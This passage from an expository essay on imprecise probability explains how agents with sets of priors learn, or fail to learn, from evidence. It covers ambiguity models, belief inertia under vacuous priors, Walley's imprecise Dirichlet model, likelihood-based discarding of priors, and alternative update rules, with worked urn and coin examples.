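Epstein and Seo (2014), in *De Finetti meets Ellsberg*, use urns to show how such an interval might arise. Each of many urns holds 100 red and blue balls. An administrator fills a fraction λ of every urn with the same mixture, in which a proportion θ of the balls are red. The remaining balls vary between urns in an unknown way. The chance of drawing red from any urn then lies between λθ and λθ + 1 − λ. If 80 of the balls are common to all the urns and half of those are red, the interval is 0.4 to 0.6.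 An agent who knew the exact composition of the common part would still have a range 0.2 wide for the next urn.

In this second model, the agent can learn the interval from data. Suppose she thinks the right interval is either 0.3 to 0.4 or 0.6 to 0.7. If about 65% of a long series of tosses land heads, she becomes nearly certain of the second interval, and her range for the next toss approaches 0.6 to 0.7. More tosses do not narrow it further. The range can shrink to a single number if the coin has one fixed chance of heads and she gave that hypothesis some probability from the start.

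Overlapping intervals are harder to tell apart. Suppose the agent gives equal probability to 0.45 to 0.55 and to 0.35 to 0.65, and that the frequency of heads settles near 0.5, which fits both. Under one natural choice of likelihoods, the probability of the narrower interval approaches

1 / (1 + w′δ / (wδ′)),

where w and w′ are the initial probabilities of the narrow and wide intervals, and δ and δ′ are half their widths. Here that gives 0.75. The agent's range for the next toss was 0.4 to 0.6 at the start. It shrinks to 0.425 to 0.575 and stays there, however many tosses she observes.

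These results depend on how the likelihoods an agent learns with relate to the beliefs she bets with, which the theory leaves open. Epstein and Seo require her choices to be consistent over time only when she learns from some trials and bets on others, so two agents who would make the same bets today could learn different things from the same tosses. Each generalization also excludes the kind of imprecision the other allows, since the first rules out doubt about whether the trials are alike and the second requires a precise distribution over intervals. Epstein and Seo suggest a form that would combine them but do not derive it from axioms.

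### Three ways to fill an urn

In *Learning Under Ambiguity*, Epstein and Schneider (2007) ask what an agent could learn from three kinds of urn. Economists use "ambiguity" to mean uncertainty without precise probabilities. Each urn holds five balls, each black or white. A fair coin toss, whose result the agent does not see, determines the colour of one of them, the "coin ball". The agent repeatedly draws a ball, looks at it and puts it back.

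In the first scenario, the agent knows that two of the other four balls are black and two are white. The chance of black is either 0.4 or 0.6, with equal probability, and repeated draws will show which. In the second, she knows only that the other four include at least one ball of each colour. She has no precise credence about the urn's composition, but it never changes, so she can still expect to learn it.

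Before the first draw, the third scenario looks the same as the second. The coin ball keeps its colour throughout, but before each draw a new administrator replaces the other four balls. The administrators know nothing about earlier urns or draws, and their only instruction is to include at least one ball of each colour. The agent can try to learn the coin ball's colour, but she has no basis for predicting what the next administrator will do and no guarantee that the frequency of black draws will ever converge.

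Epstein and Schneider's model separates what the agent tries to learn from what she does not. It has a parameter space, which lists the possible values of the fixed feature (here the colour of the coin ball), and a set of priors over those values, which in the third scenario contains only the prior that gives each colour probability 1/2. It also has a set of likelihoods, any of which might apply to any draw. If an administrator is expected to include m black balls, with m between 1 and 3, the probability of drawing black is (m + 1)/5 if the coin ball is black and m/5 if it is white.

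In this model, a theory of the data combines one prior with one likelihood for each past draw. Suppose the agent applies pointwise conditioning to every theory, and 60 of the first 100 balls are black. On one theory, every administrator put in three black balls. The chance of drawing black was then 0.8 if the coin ball is black and 0.6 if it is white, so the data are strong evidence that it is white. On another theory, every administrator put in one black ball. The chance was then 0.4 or 0.2, so the data are strong evidence that the coin ball is black. The probability that the coin ball is black was exactly 0.5 at the start, but now ranges from about 0.00003 to almost 1. The range for the probability that the next ball is black has widened from 0.3–0.7 to 0.2–0.8.

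### Discarding theories that fit badly

To prevent this, Epstein and Schneider add a rule for discarding theories. After each draw, the agent tests every theory afresh against the whole record, so a discarded theory can return. She keeps a theory only if it made the record at least α times as probable as the best-fitting theory did, where α is a number between 0 and 1. Only the best-fitting theories survive if α is 1, while she discards very little if α is close to 0. The rule applies only to theories about the past, and every likelihood remains possible for the next draw.

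When 60 of 100 drawn balls are black, the best theory on which the coin ball is white makes the record about 315 times less probable than the best theory on which it is black. If α is 0.1, every surviving theory gives a black coin ball a probability of at least 0.96. But the range does not shrink steadily. An agent with an α of 0.001 has a wider range for the coin ball after 20 draws than after 5, because a longer record can be interpreted in more ways, and at first few of those interpretations fit badly enough for her to discard.

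The table shows the probability that the next ball is black in each scenario, for an agent with an α of 0.1.

| Scenario | Before any draw | After one black ball | After a long record with 60% black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known odds | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Fixed urn, unknown composition | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.33 to 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Urns refilled before each draw | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.31 to 0.73 | 0.40 to 0.80 |

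In the third scenario, the agent becomes practically certain that the coin ball is black. This moves her range for the next draw up by 0.1 but leaves it as wide as it was before she saw anything.

Epstein and Schneider prove a general version of this result for any finite parameter space. They assume that the observed frequencies converge and that one parameter value fits them better than any other when each value is judged by its best-fitting likelihoods. They also assume that at least one prior gives that value a positive probability, and that the positive probabilities priors give it have a lower bound above zero. All the surviving theories then converge on that value, and the agent's forecast approaches the set of likelihoods for that value. If that set contains more than one likelihood, the forecast stays imprecise.

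The theories can converge on the wrong value. Suppose the coin ball is white and every administrator happens to put in three black balls. The frequency of black settles at 0.6, and the agent becomes certain that the coin ball is black. The true theory predicted that frequency exactly, but the rule compares it with theories fitted in hindsight, on which each urn happened to favour whichever colour she drew from it. After 100 draws, the true theory fits more than a hundred trillion times worse than the best of these. Epstein and Schneider regard an unbroken run of urns with three black balls as unlikely, but nothing the agent knows about the administrators makes it unlikely. Much of her certainty about the coin ball therefore comes from the rule rather than the draws.

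They also apply the model to an investor who is learning the average return on American shares. After t months, the investor's range for the average monthly return extends above and below the observed average by

λ̄ + bσ/√t.

Here σ is the monthly volatility of returns, b depends on α, and λ̄ stands for influences that the investor never expects to understand. Only the second term shrinks as the record grows. With Epstein and Schneider's values, the 79 years of returns from 1926 to 2004 leave a range about 11 percentage points wide for the average yearly return, and 2.4 of those points would remain after any number of years.

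### When the range closes

By contrast, suppose an agent has many priors but only one likelihood for each composition of the urn, and draws repeatedly from the same urn, replacing the ball each time. Massimo Marinacci proved in 2002 that this agent ends up with a precise forecast, provided every prior gives the true composition a positive probability. In Epstein and Schneider's second scenario, for example, a prior that is certain that only one of the four other balls is black can never lead to a forecast above 0.4, even if the chance of black is 0.6. Without their discarding rule, that prior would keep the agent's forecast imprecise.

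Marinacci and Massari (2019), in *Learning from ambiguous and misspecified models*, show that the range closes if the data eventually favour one of the agent's hypotheses over all the others, even if none of them is true. In one of their examples, an agent believes that she is drawing from an urn whose chance of white is either 1/3 or 2/3, but someone secretly changes the urn before every draw so that the colours repeat in the order white, white, red. The frequency of white approaches 2/3, every prior converges on that hypothesis, and the agent's forecast becomes precise. The forecast is still poor, because she gives white a chance of 2/3 even when the next ball is certain to be red.

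If the colours strictly alternate instead, the two hypotheses fit the data equally well after every even number of draws. Suppose the agent has two priors, one of which gives the hypothesis of 2/3 a probability of 1/2 and the other 3/4. The forecasts start at 1/2 and 7/12 and return to those values after every second draw, so the range is as wide after a million draws as it was at the start.

Ties of this kind are rare if the true chance could be any number, so lasting ambiguity would be the exception, as Marinacci and Massari note. But they are reluctant to conclude that lasting ambiguity is rare in practice. Researchers have proposed several models of stock returns and, despite the enormous amount of data, have not established by testing which is best.

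In an experiment reported in *Learning under ambiguity* (2025), subjects saw varying numbers of draws from an urn, then bet on an event whose probability depended on the urn's unknown proportion of winning chips. More draws brought their attitudes closer to ambiguity neutrality, that is, treating an ambiguous bet like one with known odds. *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and nonvanishing ambiguity* cites an earlier experiment in which departures from standard expected-utility behaviour did not disappear, and develops a model in which ambiguity can persist even with a single urn. Neither experiment settles what an ideal agent should do, since people may make ambiguity-averse choices for reasons other than having a wide credal set.

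### Stationarity and changes of regime

In many processes the order of events matters, so they are not exchangeable. For instance, a rainy day is more likely after another rainy day. A weaker symmetry, stationarity, is often enough for learning. A process is stationary if the probability of any pattern does not depend on when the pattern begins, so that two rainy days followed by a dry one are as probable starting today as starting a century from now. Every exchangeable process is stationary, but in a stationary process the order of past events can affect the probability of the next one.

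A stationary process is ergodic if the frequency of every pattern in one endless record is certain to approach that pattern's probability. One such record is then enough to learn the process's probabilities. Tosses of a single coin with a fixed chance of heads are ergodic. Suppose instead that someone picks at random between two coins, whose chances of heads are 0.4 and 0.6, and tosses the chosen coin forever. Each toss has a 0.5 probability of heads, and the process is stationary. But it is not ergodic, because the frequency of heads will approach either 0.4 or 0.6, not 0.5.

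Every stationary process is a mixture of ergodic ones, just as every exchangeable process is a mixture of coin-tossing processes with fixed chances. An infinite record shows which ergodic process produced it. An agent whose credal set contains only stationary processes is therefore in a similar position to one who is sure that a coin's chance is fixed. If the conditions for merging hold, she can hope that a long record will make her forecasts precise.

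Changes of regime need not spoil this. Suppose 10% of the parts a machine makes are faulty on its good setting and 50% on its bad one. The setting switches with a fixed probability before each part is made. This process is stationary and ergodic, and an observer can learn the switching probability from a long record. If that probability is 0.05, and an inspection shows that the machine is now on its good setting, the next part has a probability of 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.12 of being faulty. Epstein and Schneider point out that in models like this the agent never stops learning about the current regime, but she knows the law by which regimes change.

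Now suppose that the switching probability before each part could be anything from 0 to 0.2, and that it varies for reasons the agent does not understand. After the same inspection, her range for the next part is 0.10 to 0.18. For the tenth part from now it is 0.10 to 0.30, because the machine will have had more chances to switch. These ranges are the same whether she has a record of ten parts or ten million, because the record does not constrain how likely the next switch is.

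Even a fixed switching probability can be hard to learn if switches are rare. If the stock market changed regime about once every 25 years, Epstein and Schneider's 79 years of data would contain 948 monthly returns but only about three regime changes. The investor would have plenty of evidence about returns within each regime but very little about how often regimes end.

A stable overall frequency is not enough either. De Cooman and Miranda describe a sequence in which runs where an event always occurs alternate with runs where it never does. The runs keep getting longer, and the overall frequency approaches 1/2. By the millionth observation, the runs are about a thousand observations long. An agent who treated the sequence as exchangeable would by then have a nearly precise forecast of 1/2 for each observation. The agent would expect the event to occur about 50 times in the next hundred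 observations, but it would usually occur either every time or not at all.

An agent could detect those runs by looking at the order of the observations. But Epstein and Schneider note that many processes have chances that keep changing, yet no finite sample can distinguish them from a process with fixed chances. At least some of the evidence that trials are alike must then come from outside the observations, for example from seeing that nobody touches the urn between draws.

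## Why a vacuous prior never narrows

Even an agent who knows that the trials are alike may learn nothing from them if her credal set is wide enough at the start. *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* (Rinard 2013) gives a simple example. Either all the marbles in an urn are green or exactly one in ten is, and the agent has no idea which. She has a vacuous prior, so her probability that they are all green ranges from 0 to 1. She draws a marble and puts it back four billion times, and every marble she draws is green. Her probability still ranges from 0 to 1. Philosophers call this failure to narrow "belief inertia".

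### The odds argument

The reason is easiest to see with odds. A probability of p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), and Bayes' rule then takes the form

new odds on H = old odds on H × p(E | H) / p(E | not H).

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. A green marble has probability 1 if all the marbles are green and 1/10 otherwise, so each green draw multiplies every member's odds by 10. This moves every member between 0 and 1 upwards, but it leaves no gap at the bottom of the range. After six green draws, the member that began at about one in a million is at about 0.5, and a member that began at about one in a trillion is now at about one in a million. For any probability q strictly between 0 and 1, the member now at q began with odds of q/(1 − q) divided by the likelihood ratio of all the evidence so far. The range from 0 to 1 therefore maps onto itself. If the range includes the endpoints,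 the members there never move.

The agent's forecasts don't improve either. Her probability that the next marble is green ranges from 0.1 to 1 after four billion draws, as it did before the first.

The argument works only if the likelihood ratio is neither zero nor infinite. A single white marble would be impossible if all the marbles were green, so every member that began below 1 would fall to exactly 0. The agent would discard the member that began at 1, because it gave a white marble probability 0. Her credence that all the marbles are green would then be precisely 0, whereas four billion green marbles leave her range unchanged.

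Schervish and Seidenfeld's conditions for merging exclude the vacuous range whether or not it includes 0 and 1. The members at 0 and 1 disagree about what is impossible, and without them the set lacks its boundary. In this example, trimming the range slightly would restore learning. If it had started at 0.00001 to 0.99999, ten green draws would have raised its lower end to 0.99999.

### Joyce's coin

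Trimming is less effective when there are more than two hypotheses. In an example that Vallinder adapts from Joyce, an agent knows only that a coin's chance of heads is somewhere from 0 to 1. Each member of her credal set has a probability distribution over the possible chances, and its probability of heads on the next toss is the mean of that distribution. Her evidence doesn't rule out any distribution, so her range for heads is 0 to 1. She then tosses the coin 1,000 times and gets 500 heads. Her range for the next toss is still 0 to 1, although most people would now be confident that the coin is close to fair.

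Beta distributions, a family of distributions over the numbers between 0 and 1, make this easy to check. Each has two positive parameters, α and β, which work like the numbers of heads and tails that a member has already seen. The member's probability of heads is α/(α + β) at the start and

(α + h) / (α + β + n)

after h heads in n tosses. A member with parameters 4,009 and 1, for example, still gives heads a probability of 0.9 after the 1,000 tosses. Other choices of the parameters give every other value strictly between 0 and 1.

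Joyce accepts this result. In a passage Vallinder quotes, he writes that "you cannot learn anything in cases of pronounced ignorance", because learning requires some prior view about how possible data should change one's opinions. The agent's credal set contains some members that a single toss would move a long way and others that a thousand tosses would barely move. Joyce thinks that if she knows nothing about the coin, she has no basis for favoring either group.

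### Excluding extreme priors

The member with parameters 4,009 and 1 initially assigned heads a probability of 0.99975. Joyce describes, but does not endorse, a remedy that would exclude such extreme members. The agent would keep only members whose initial probability of heads lies within some interval, such as 0.1 to 0.9. She would also require each member to assign some probability to every range of possible chances, so that no member rules out the truth in advance.

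Vallinder proves that evidence never narrows a vacuous prior. For any number of tosses n, any number of heads h, and any value c inside the permitted interval, some permitted member gives heads a probability of exactly c after those tosses.

To find such a member, let N stand for α + β. A beta distribution has a mean of c after the tosses if (α + h)/(N + n) = c, which rearranges to

α/N = c + (cn − h)/N.

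The left-hand side is the member's initial probability of heads. As N grows, the last term shrinks towards zero, so the initial probability gets as close to c as we like. Since c is inside the permitted interval, the initial probability is too once N is large enough. Every beta distribution also gives some probability to every range of chances, so the member meets both requirements.

For a value of 0.8 after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the last term is 300/N. If N is 4,000, the initial probability is 0.875, which gives parameters of 3,500 and 500. This member starts inside the interval from 0.1 to 0.9, and after the 1,000 tosses it still gives heads a probability of 4,000/5,000 = 0.8. After a million tosses with half landing heads, a member with parameters of 3,500,000 and 500,000 would also give heads a probability of 0.8.

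The agent's range after any evidence therefore includes her whole initial range, and it can be wider. For example, one member divides almost all its probability equally between chances very close to 0.99 and chances very close to 0.001, and spreads less than one part in 10<sup>710</sup> over all the others. Its initial probability of heads is about 0.5. Both groups of chances fit 500 heads in 1,000 tosses very badly, but those near 0.001 fit far worse, so after the tosses this member gives heads a probability of about 0.99. Similar members end up as close to 0 or 1 as we like. So if the agent starts with every prior that gives heads a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, the tosses widen her range to 0–1.

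### Stubborn members

Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, separates two features of a beta distribution. One is its starting value γ, the initial probability of heads. The other is its strength λ, which equals α + β. After n tosses, the probability of heads is

n/(n + λ) × (observed frequency) + λ/(n + λ) × γ.

The member's estimate is therefore a weighted average of the data and its starting value, which counts as much as λ tosses. Every member in the table starts at 0.875.

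| Strength λ | Parameters α and β | After 1,000 tosses, half heads | After 100,000 tosses, half heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 and 1 | 0.503 | 0.500 |
| 400 | 350 and 50 | 0.607 | 0.501 |
| 4,000 | 3,500 and 500 | 0.800 | 0.514 |
| 40,000 | 35,000 and 5,000 | 0.866 | 0.607 |
| 400,000 | 350,000 and 50,000 | 0.874 | 0.800 |

Each of these members would approach 0.5 if the tosses continued to split evenly. But if the set has no upper limit on λ, it always contains members whose λ is so large that the tosses so far have not moved them much.

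An extreme starting value does little harm on its own. A member that starts at 0.999 with a strength of 2 moves to 0.501 after the 1,000 tosses. If every member had a strength of 2 and the starting values covered everything between 0 and 1, the agent's range would shrink from 0–1 to 0.499–0.501. Bradley concludes that removing extreme starting values is neither sufficient nor necessary for learning.

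This is consistent with the odds argument, which assumes that the evidence multiplies every member's odds by the same number. Here the 1,000 tosses divide the odds of the member at 0.999 by about 1,000 and multiply those of the member at 0.001 by about the same factor. A range of 0 to 1 for the next toss can therefore still narrow, depending on which functions produce it.

Vallinder's paper contains a mistake on this point. It suggests that learning becomes possible if the set contains only beta distributions for which

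β/m ≤ α ≤ mβ,

where m is some fixed number. The same suggestion appears in *Bayesian Variations* (2018), Vallinder's doctoral thesis. But if m is 7, the condition admits every member in the table, along with stronger ones in the same ratio. It confines the starting value to between 0.125 and 0.875 and puts no limit on the strength. After any number of tosses, the agent's range still covers everything between 0.125 and 0.875, as Vallinder's own theorem would lead us to expect. A limit on the sum of the parameters would restore learning, but a limit on their ratio does not.

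### From one coin to almost everything

Vallinder argues that if an agent adopts a credal set for Joyce's reasons, her inertia won't be limited to a strange coin, which she might tolerate if she could still learn about everything else. Joyce is an evidentialist, who holds that our beliefs should go no further than our evidence supports. On his view, a rational agent's credal set contains exactly the probability functions compatible with her evidence.

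Part of the appeal of this view is that precise credences cannot be neutral about everything at once. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* (2024) describes an agent who assigns a probability of 0.5 to each side of an unfamiliar coin. She thinks one head would raise the probability of another to 0.51. Her probability of two heads in a row is then 0.5 × 0.51 = 0.255, so she is almost three times as confident that it won't happen as that it will, although she has no evidence against it. In a vacuous credal set, the probabilities of two heads in a row, ten heads in a row, and the negation of each all range from 0 to 1.

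Elkin (2017), in *Imprecise Probability in Epistemology*, defends vacuous priors on similar grounds. John Norton proposed that an agent completely ignorant about a claim should have the same attitude to it as to its negation. An agent who divides her credence equally among three possibilities fails this test, because she gives each of them 1/3 and its negation 2/3. With more possibilities, her credence in each gets closer to outright disbelief. Elkin points out that an agent who gives each possibility a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1 passes the test however many possibilities there are.

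Vallinder concludes that before an evidentialist has any evidence, her credal set should range from 0 to 1 for any claim that is neither necessarily true nor necessarily false. Some constraints on the set seem reasonable even then. If she were to learn that the chance of rain is 0.3, every member should give rain a probability of 0.3. If she were to learn that a coin is symmetrical in all relevant respects, every member should give heads a probability of 0.5. But these constraints determine only what she should believe if she learns such things, not how probable those things are to begin with, so they leave her initial range for rain or heads at 0 to 1. She might also require every member to give a positive probability to everything possible, but this would exclude only the endpoints.

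No actual person has ever been in this position, but Vallinder thinks the argument still applies to actual people. We can treat a prior as a record of an agent's standards for interpreting evidence. Joyce's verdicts about particular urns and coins already depend on assumptions about those standards, because an agent with different priors could reach a precise credence from the same evidence.

The agent could narrow her range by learning the chance of an event, but outside textbook examples people rarely learn chances directly. She could infer the chance from a physical symmetry, but then she would need to know that other factors, such as the size of the coin and the time of day, make no difference. That knowledge depends on physical theories, and her credence in those also ranges from 0 to 1. She could defer to an expert, but she has no way to become confident that someone is an expert, and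 the expert would have faced the same difficulties. Vallinder concludes that her credence in any claim remains maximally imprecise unless her evidence logically entails the claim or its negation. He calls this global belief inertia.

Suppose that the set contains every probability function and that evidence E neither entails H nor rules it out. Then for any number q between 0 and 1, some function in the set gives probability q to "E and H" and 1 − q to "E and not H". After the agent learns E, this function gives H a probability of q, so her range for H is still 0 to 1. For example, learning that a billion ravens were black leaves her range for the next one being black at 0 to 1. She can make some comparisons, since every function in the set gives four heads in a row at least as high a probability as five, but she cannot say that the next raven is more likely to be black than white.

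Vallinder infers permanent inertia from wide initial ranges. This inference depends on the set also containing the stubborn members. Wide ranges alone are not enough, since a set whose members all have a strength of 2 can start with a range of 0 to 1 for the next toss and still narrow. An evidentialist has to include the stubborn members, because without evidence she has no grounds for excluding any particular way of responding to it.

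### What is at fault?

The statistician Peter Walley, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought it appropriate that vacuous priors lead to vacuous conclusions, since he regarded complete ignorance as a rather trivial state. Bradley agrees about complete ignorance. If an agent knows nothing about two claims A and B, not even whether they are about the same subject, then nothing determines how learning A should affect her credence in B. With coin tosses, her credal set will include members that become nearly certain of tails after seeing heads. But an agent who knows she is tossing one coin with a fixed bias is not completely ignorant. She can exclude those members, and Bradley thinks she should be able to learn.

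Rinard argues that a range of 0 to 1 is wrong even before the agent has any evidence. Suppose one urn holds a million marbles, all green except one white, and the agent knows nothing about the colours in a second urn. She should be more confident of drawing green from the first urn than from the second. Every member of her credal set must then give green from the second urn a probability below 0.999999, so her range cannot extend to 1. On Rinard's view, a lack of evidence is a reason to be far from certain, so it limits which functions belong in the set.

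Rinard also rejects an argument for the wide range that appeals to chances. According to this argument, the agent's set needs a member at every number because, for all she knows, the second urn's chance of green could be any number. But a member can give green a probability of 0.5 without ruling out any composition of the urn. Joyce himself holds that if a fair coin toss decides between an urn with only blue balls and one with only red balls, the probability of drawing blue should be exactly 0.5, although the chance is now either 0 or 1. Rinard's arguments are a good reason to reject the vacuous range, but rejecting it does not by itself restore learning about Joyce's coin, because Vallinder's theorem applies to any interval of starting values, however far its ends are from 0 and 1.

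Vallinder also considers the reply that the fault lies with extreme evidentialism, not with imprecise credences. If a precise Bayesian allowed any prior that meets the two requirements Joyce described, an agent could choose one that a thousand tosses would barely change. Most Bayesians would call that irrational, and an imprecise Bayesian could use whatever principle they used to forbid such a prior to keep it out of the credal set.

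Vallinder grants that inertia is no objection to imprecise credences as such, and *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* also limits the objection to evidentialists. But Vallinder still thinks the problem is worse for the imprecise evidentialist, who requires every agent to include stubborn priors, than for a precise Bayesian who merely permits them. A precise agent with a stubborn beta prior will eventually approach the coin's true chance, while the imprecise agent's range never narrows. Vallinder adds that nobody has yet found a satisfactory principle for excluding stubborn priors.

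The reply seems right about where the fault lies, since a credal set need not contain stubborn members. But Joyce objected to precise credences because they go beyond the evidence, and an agent who excludes stubborn members without evidence against them does the same. Vallinder suggests that a defender of imprecise credences could answer that the two differ in degree, since a precise prior goes far beyond the evidence when the agent could stay closer to it.

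## Ways to restore learning, and what they cost

Joyce's credal set prevents learning because there is no limit to how much evidence it can take to shift its members. The simplest remedy is to impose a limit.

### Limiting the strength of the priors

Peter Walley developed a model that does this, now known as the imprecise Dirichlet model. For a coin, the agent chooses a number s and admits every beta prior whose strength is at most s, whatever its starting value. After k heads in n tosses, her range for heads on the next toss runs from

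k/(n + s) to (k + s)/(n + s).

The lower end comes from members of strength s that started close to 0, and the upper end from members that started close to 1. After n tosses the width is s/(n + s), so for a given s it depends only on the number of tosses. If s is 2, the width falls from 1 to about 0.002 after 1,000 tosses. The width reaches 0.01 after 198 tosses if s is 2, and after 9,900 if s is 100.

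Every choice of s gives a set that converges on the coin's chance, so Bradley concludes that a large class of credal sets avoids inertia. These sets are counterexamples to Clinton Castro and Casey Hart's claim that an agent whose range for heads starts as 0 to 1 must keep that range whatever she observes.

These sets avoid inertia because they are not truly vacuous. Every member treats the tosses as exchangeable and considers two tosses more likely to match than to differ. A member of strength λ gives "one head and one tail" a probability of at most λ/(2(λ + 1)). If s is 2, the limit is 1/3, so an agent with no view about the first toss is at least twice as confident that the first two tosses will match as that they will differ. If s is 100, the limit is 0.495 and she has almost no such opinion, but 1,000 tosses still leave her with a range of 0.45 to 0.55. Fast learning therefore depends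 on a strong initial suspicion that the coin is biased one way or the other.

Bradley thinks the agent's choice of s reflects how much epistemic risk she is willing to take. She might decide, for instance, that ten heads in a row should raise her lower probability for heads to at least 0.5, which means s can be at most 10. Castro and Hart argue that an agent who wants to avoid arbitrary credences must include every prior consistent with her evidence. Bradley answers that a limit based on her attitude to risk is not arbitrary, and that requiring everyone to use the same s would be too demanding. This reply is reasonable for most Bayesians, but a strict evidentialist cannot use it, because an attitude to risk is not evidence about the coin.

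The model does preserve one kind of neutrality that precise priors lack. Bradley illustrates this with a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 metres. An agent who is indifferent between the two halves of the range of lengths gives probability 1/2 to the next cube having a side of at most 1 metre. But such a cube has faces of at most 1 square metre, and faces can be up to 4 square metres, so an agent who is indifferent between the four quarters of the range of areas gives the same event probability 1/4. In Walley's model, the range of probabilities for this event starts at 0 to 1 under either description, and after n cubes it depends only on s, n and how many of the cubes had sides of at most 1 metre.

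Philosophers usually turn a rule for precise credences into a rule for imprecise ones by applying it to each member of the set. Moss (2021, *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*) thinks some rules should instead apply to the set as a whole, including one that forbids inertia. This fits Joyce's coin, where every beta prior learns and only the set fails to. Bradley objects that a limit on strength applies to members one at a time. That is true of a particular limit, such as 100, but "there is some limit that no member exceeds" is a requirement on the set, since any single beta prior meets it trivially. An agent who accepts only this general requirement will eventually learn, but she can't calculate a range until she picks a specific limit.

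### Imperfect observations

So far the agent has observed every toss directly. In 2009 Alberto Piatti and colleagues proved that near-ignorance of this kind can persist through any amount of data when she observes the relevant category only indirectly.

Suppose a machine reports the colour of each marble drawn from an urn, is right 90% of the time, and reports ten black marbles in a row. With s = 2, if the agent had seen ten black marbles herself, her range for the next one being black would be 0.83 to 1. With only the machine's reports, her range is still 0 to 1.

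For example, one member starts with a probability of one in a trillion that a marble is black. Almost all of its probability is on urns with practically no black marbles. Seeing ten black marbles directly would count so heavily against those urns that its probability of black would rise to 0.83. But the machine has a one in ten billion chance of making ten errors in a row, and given this member's starting probabilities, that explains ten reports of black much better than an urn with many black marbles does. After the reports, its probability of black is still below one in ten thousand. Further reports would eventually raise it, but other members of the set start even closer to 0, so the range would never narrow, even if the machine were right 99.99% of the time.

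Extreme starting values did little harm when the agent could see the tosses, but here they cause the inertia. If she also limits the starting values to between 0.01 and 0.99, the ten reports narrow her range to between 0.81 and nearly 1. She then has to justify two limits instead of one. Few measurements are free of error, so this seriously restricts what Walley's model can do for an agent who wants to start from near-ignorance.

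### Discarding members that predicted badly

The agent can also use the evidence to remove members from the set, rather than restricting the set in advance. Under maximum-likelihood updating, she keeps only the members that assigned the evidence the highest probability and applies Bayes' rule to those. A likelihood cutoff, like Epstein and Schneider's, is more lenient. It removes only members that assigned the evidence less than α times the highest probability any member assigned it.

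Rinard's urn, in which either all the marbles or one in ten are green, shows how quickly this works. A member that began with a probability of p that they are all green gave n green draws a probability of

p + (1 − p)/10<sup>n</sup>.

The member that best predicted the green draws began with a credence of 1 and gave the draws a probability of 1. With an α of 0.1, the agent therefore discards every member that gave them a probability below 0.1. After three green draws, this removes the members that began with a credence below about 0.099, and the lowest remaining credence has risen to 0.991.

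| Green marbles drawn | Pointwise conditioning | Cutoff of 0.001 | Cutoff of 0.1 | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.91 to 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.991 to 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 to 1 | 0.90 to 1 | 0.9991 to 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 to 1 | 0.99 to 1 | 0.9999 to 1 | 1 |

Maximum-likelihood updating is too aggressive, because it makes the agent certain that all the marbles are green after seeing one green marble. The cutoffs give more sensible results, but the table shows that they depend heavily on α, and the evidence doesn't determine α's value.

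A cutoff also works for Joyce's coin, even if the credal set contains every possible prior over the coin's chance. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss ranges from 0.466 to 0.534 with an α of 0.1, and from 0.441 to 0.559 with an α of 0.001. The stubborn member with parameters of 3,500 and 500 fits the tosses about 10<sup>131</sup> times worse than the best member, so the agent discards it under any reasonable cutoff. However, making the range ten times narrower takes about a hundred times as many tosses, compared with about ten times as many in Walley's model.

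An evidentialist should find this more attractive than a limit on strength, since members leave the set because of evidence against them. But if the agent discards members permanently, her conclusions can depend on the order of the evidence. Suppose she uses maximum-likelihood updating for the urn that is either mostly black or mostly white, and starts with a range of 0.2 to 0.8 for "mostly black". If she draws a black marble first, only the member at 0.8 remains, and it rises to 0.92. A white marble then returns it to 0.8. If she draws the white marble first, only the member at 0.2 remains, and she ends at 0.2 after drawing the black one.

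She can avoid this by testing all the original members against the whole record every time, as Epstein and Schneider require. One black and one white marble are equally likely from either urn, so she keeps every member and the range is 0.2 to 0.8, whichever colour is drawn first. But she has to remember her original set as well as the whole record.

Discarding priors doesn't guarantee that the range will close. A fixed α limits how far a prior can fall behind over the whole record, so the shortfall it allows per observation shrinks towards zero. The rule in *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and nonvanishing ambiguity* lets the total permitted shortfall grow with the record. Each prior's score is the average log-likelihood of the hypotheses it covers, weighted by their prior probabilities. The scores are negative, and a prior is kept if the absolute value of its score is at most a fixed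 multiple of the best score's. This multiple, the "stubbornness" parameter, is at least 1.

Suppose an urn holds a hundred marbles, each member of the set is certain of a different composition, and half of all draws are black. If the parameter is 1.1, the members certain of 33 to 67 black marbles pass however long the record gets, so the agent's range for the next draw being black stays at 0.33 to 0.67. This is intended, since the model is meant to describe experimental subjects whose ambiguity-averse choices persist. The model is less appealing as advice, because the agent keeps members despite overwhelming evidence against them.

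### Changing the update rule

Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, compare pointwise conditioning with two older rivals, Dempster's rule and the geometric rule. After evidence E, Dempster's rule sets the upper probability of an event A to

(upper probability of A and E) / (upper probability of E),

while the geometric rule sets the lower probability of A to

(lower probability of A and E) / (lower probability of E).

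In both cases, the other end of the range is 1 minus the corresponding value for "not A". Unlike pointwise conditioning, both rules can take the numerator and denominator from different members.

Gong and Meng illustrate the difference with an invented poll before the 2016 US election. In it, 40% of respondents state both their party and their preferred candidate, evenly split among the four combinations. Another 20% state only a party and 20% only a candidate, again evenly split, and the remaining 20% state neither. Clinton's share could therefore be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. If we learn that a respondent is a Democrat, what should we conclude about the chance that they prefer Clinton?

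The geometric rule uses only the respondents who said they were Democrats, which gives a range of 0.33 to 0.67. Dempster's rule adds everyone who left the party question blank and treats them all as Democrats, which gives 0.29 to 0.71. Pointwise conditioning allows any pattern among the blank answers, including one in which all the undeclared Democrats support the same candidate, and gives 0.17 to 0.83. Gong and Meng prove that the range from pointwise conditioning is always at least as wide as the ranges from the other two rules.

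They also prove that neither pointwise conditioning nor the geometric rule can narrow a range of 0 to 1 if the evidence has a lower probability above zero. Dempster's rule can narrow such a range. In Rinard's urn, it gives "all green" a range of 0.9 to 1 after one green marble and 0.99 to 1 after two.

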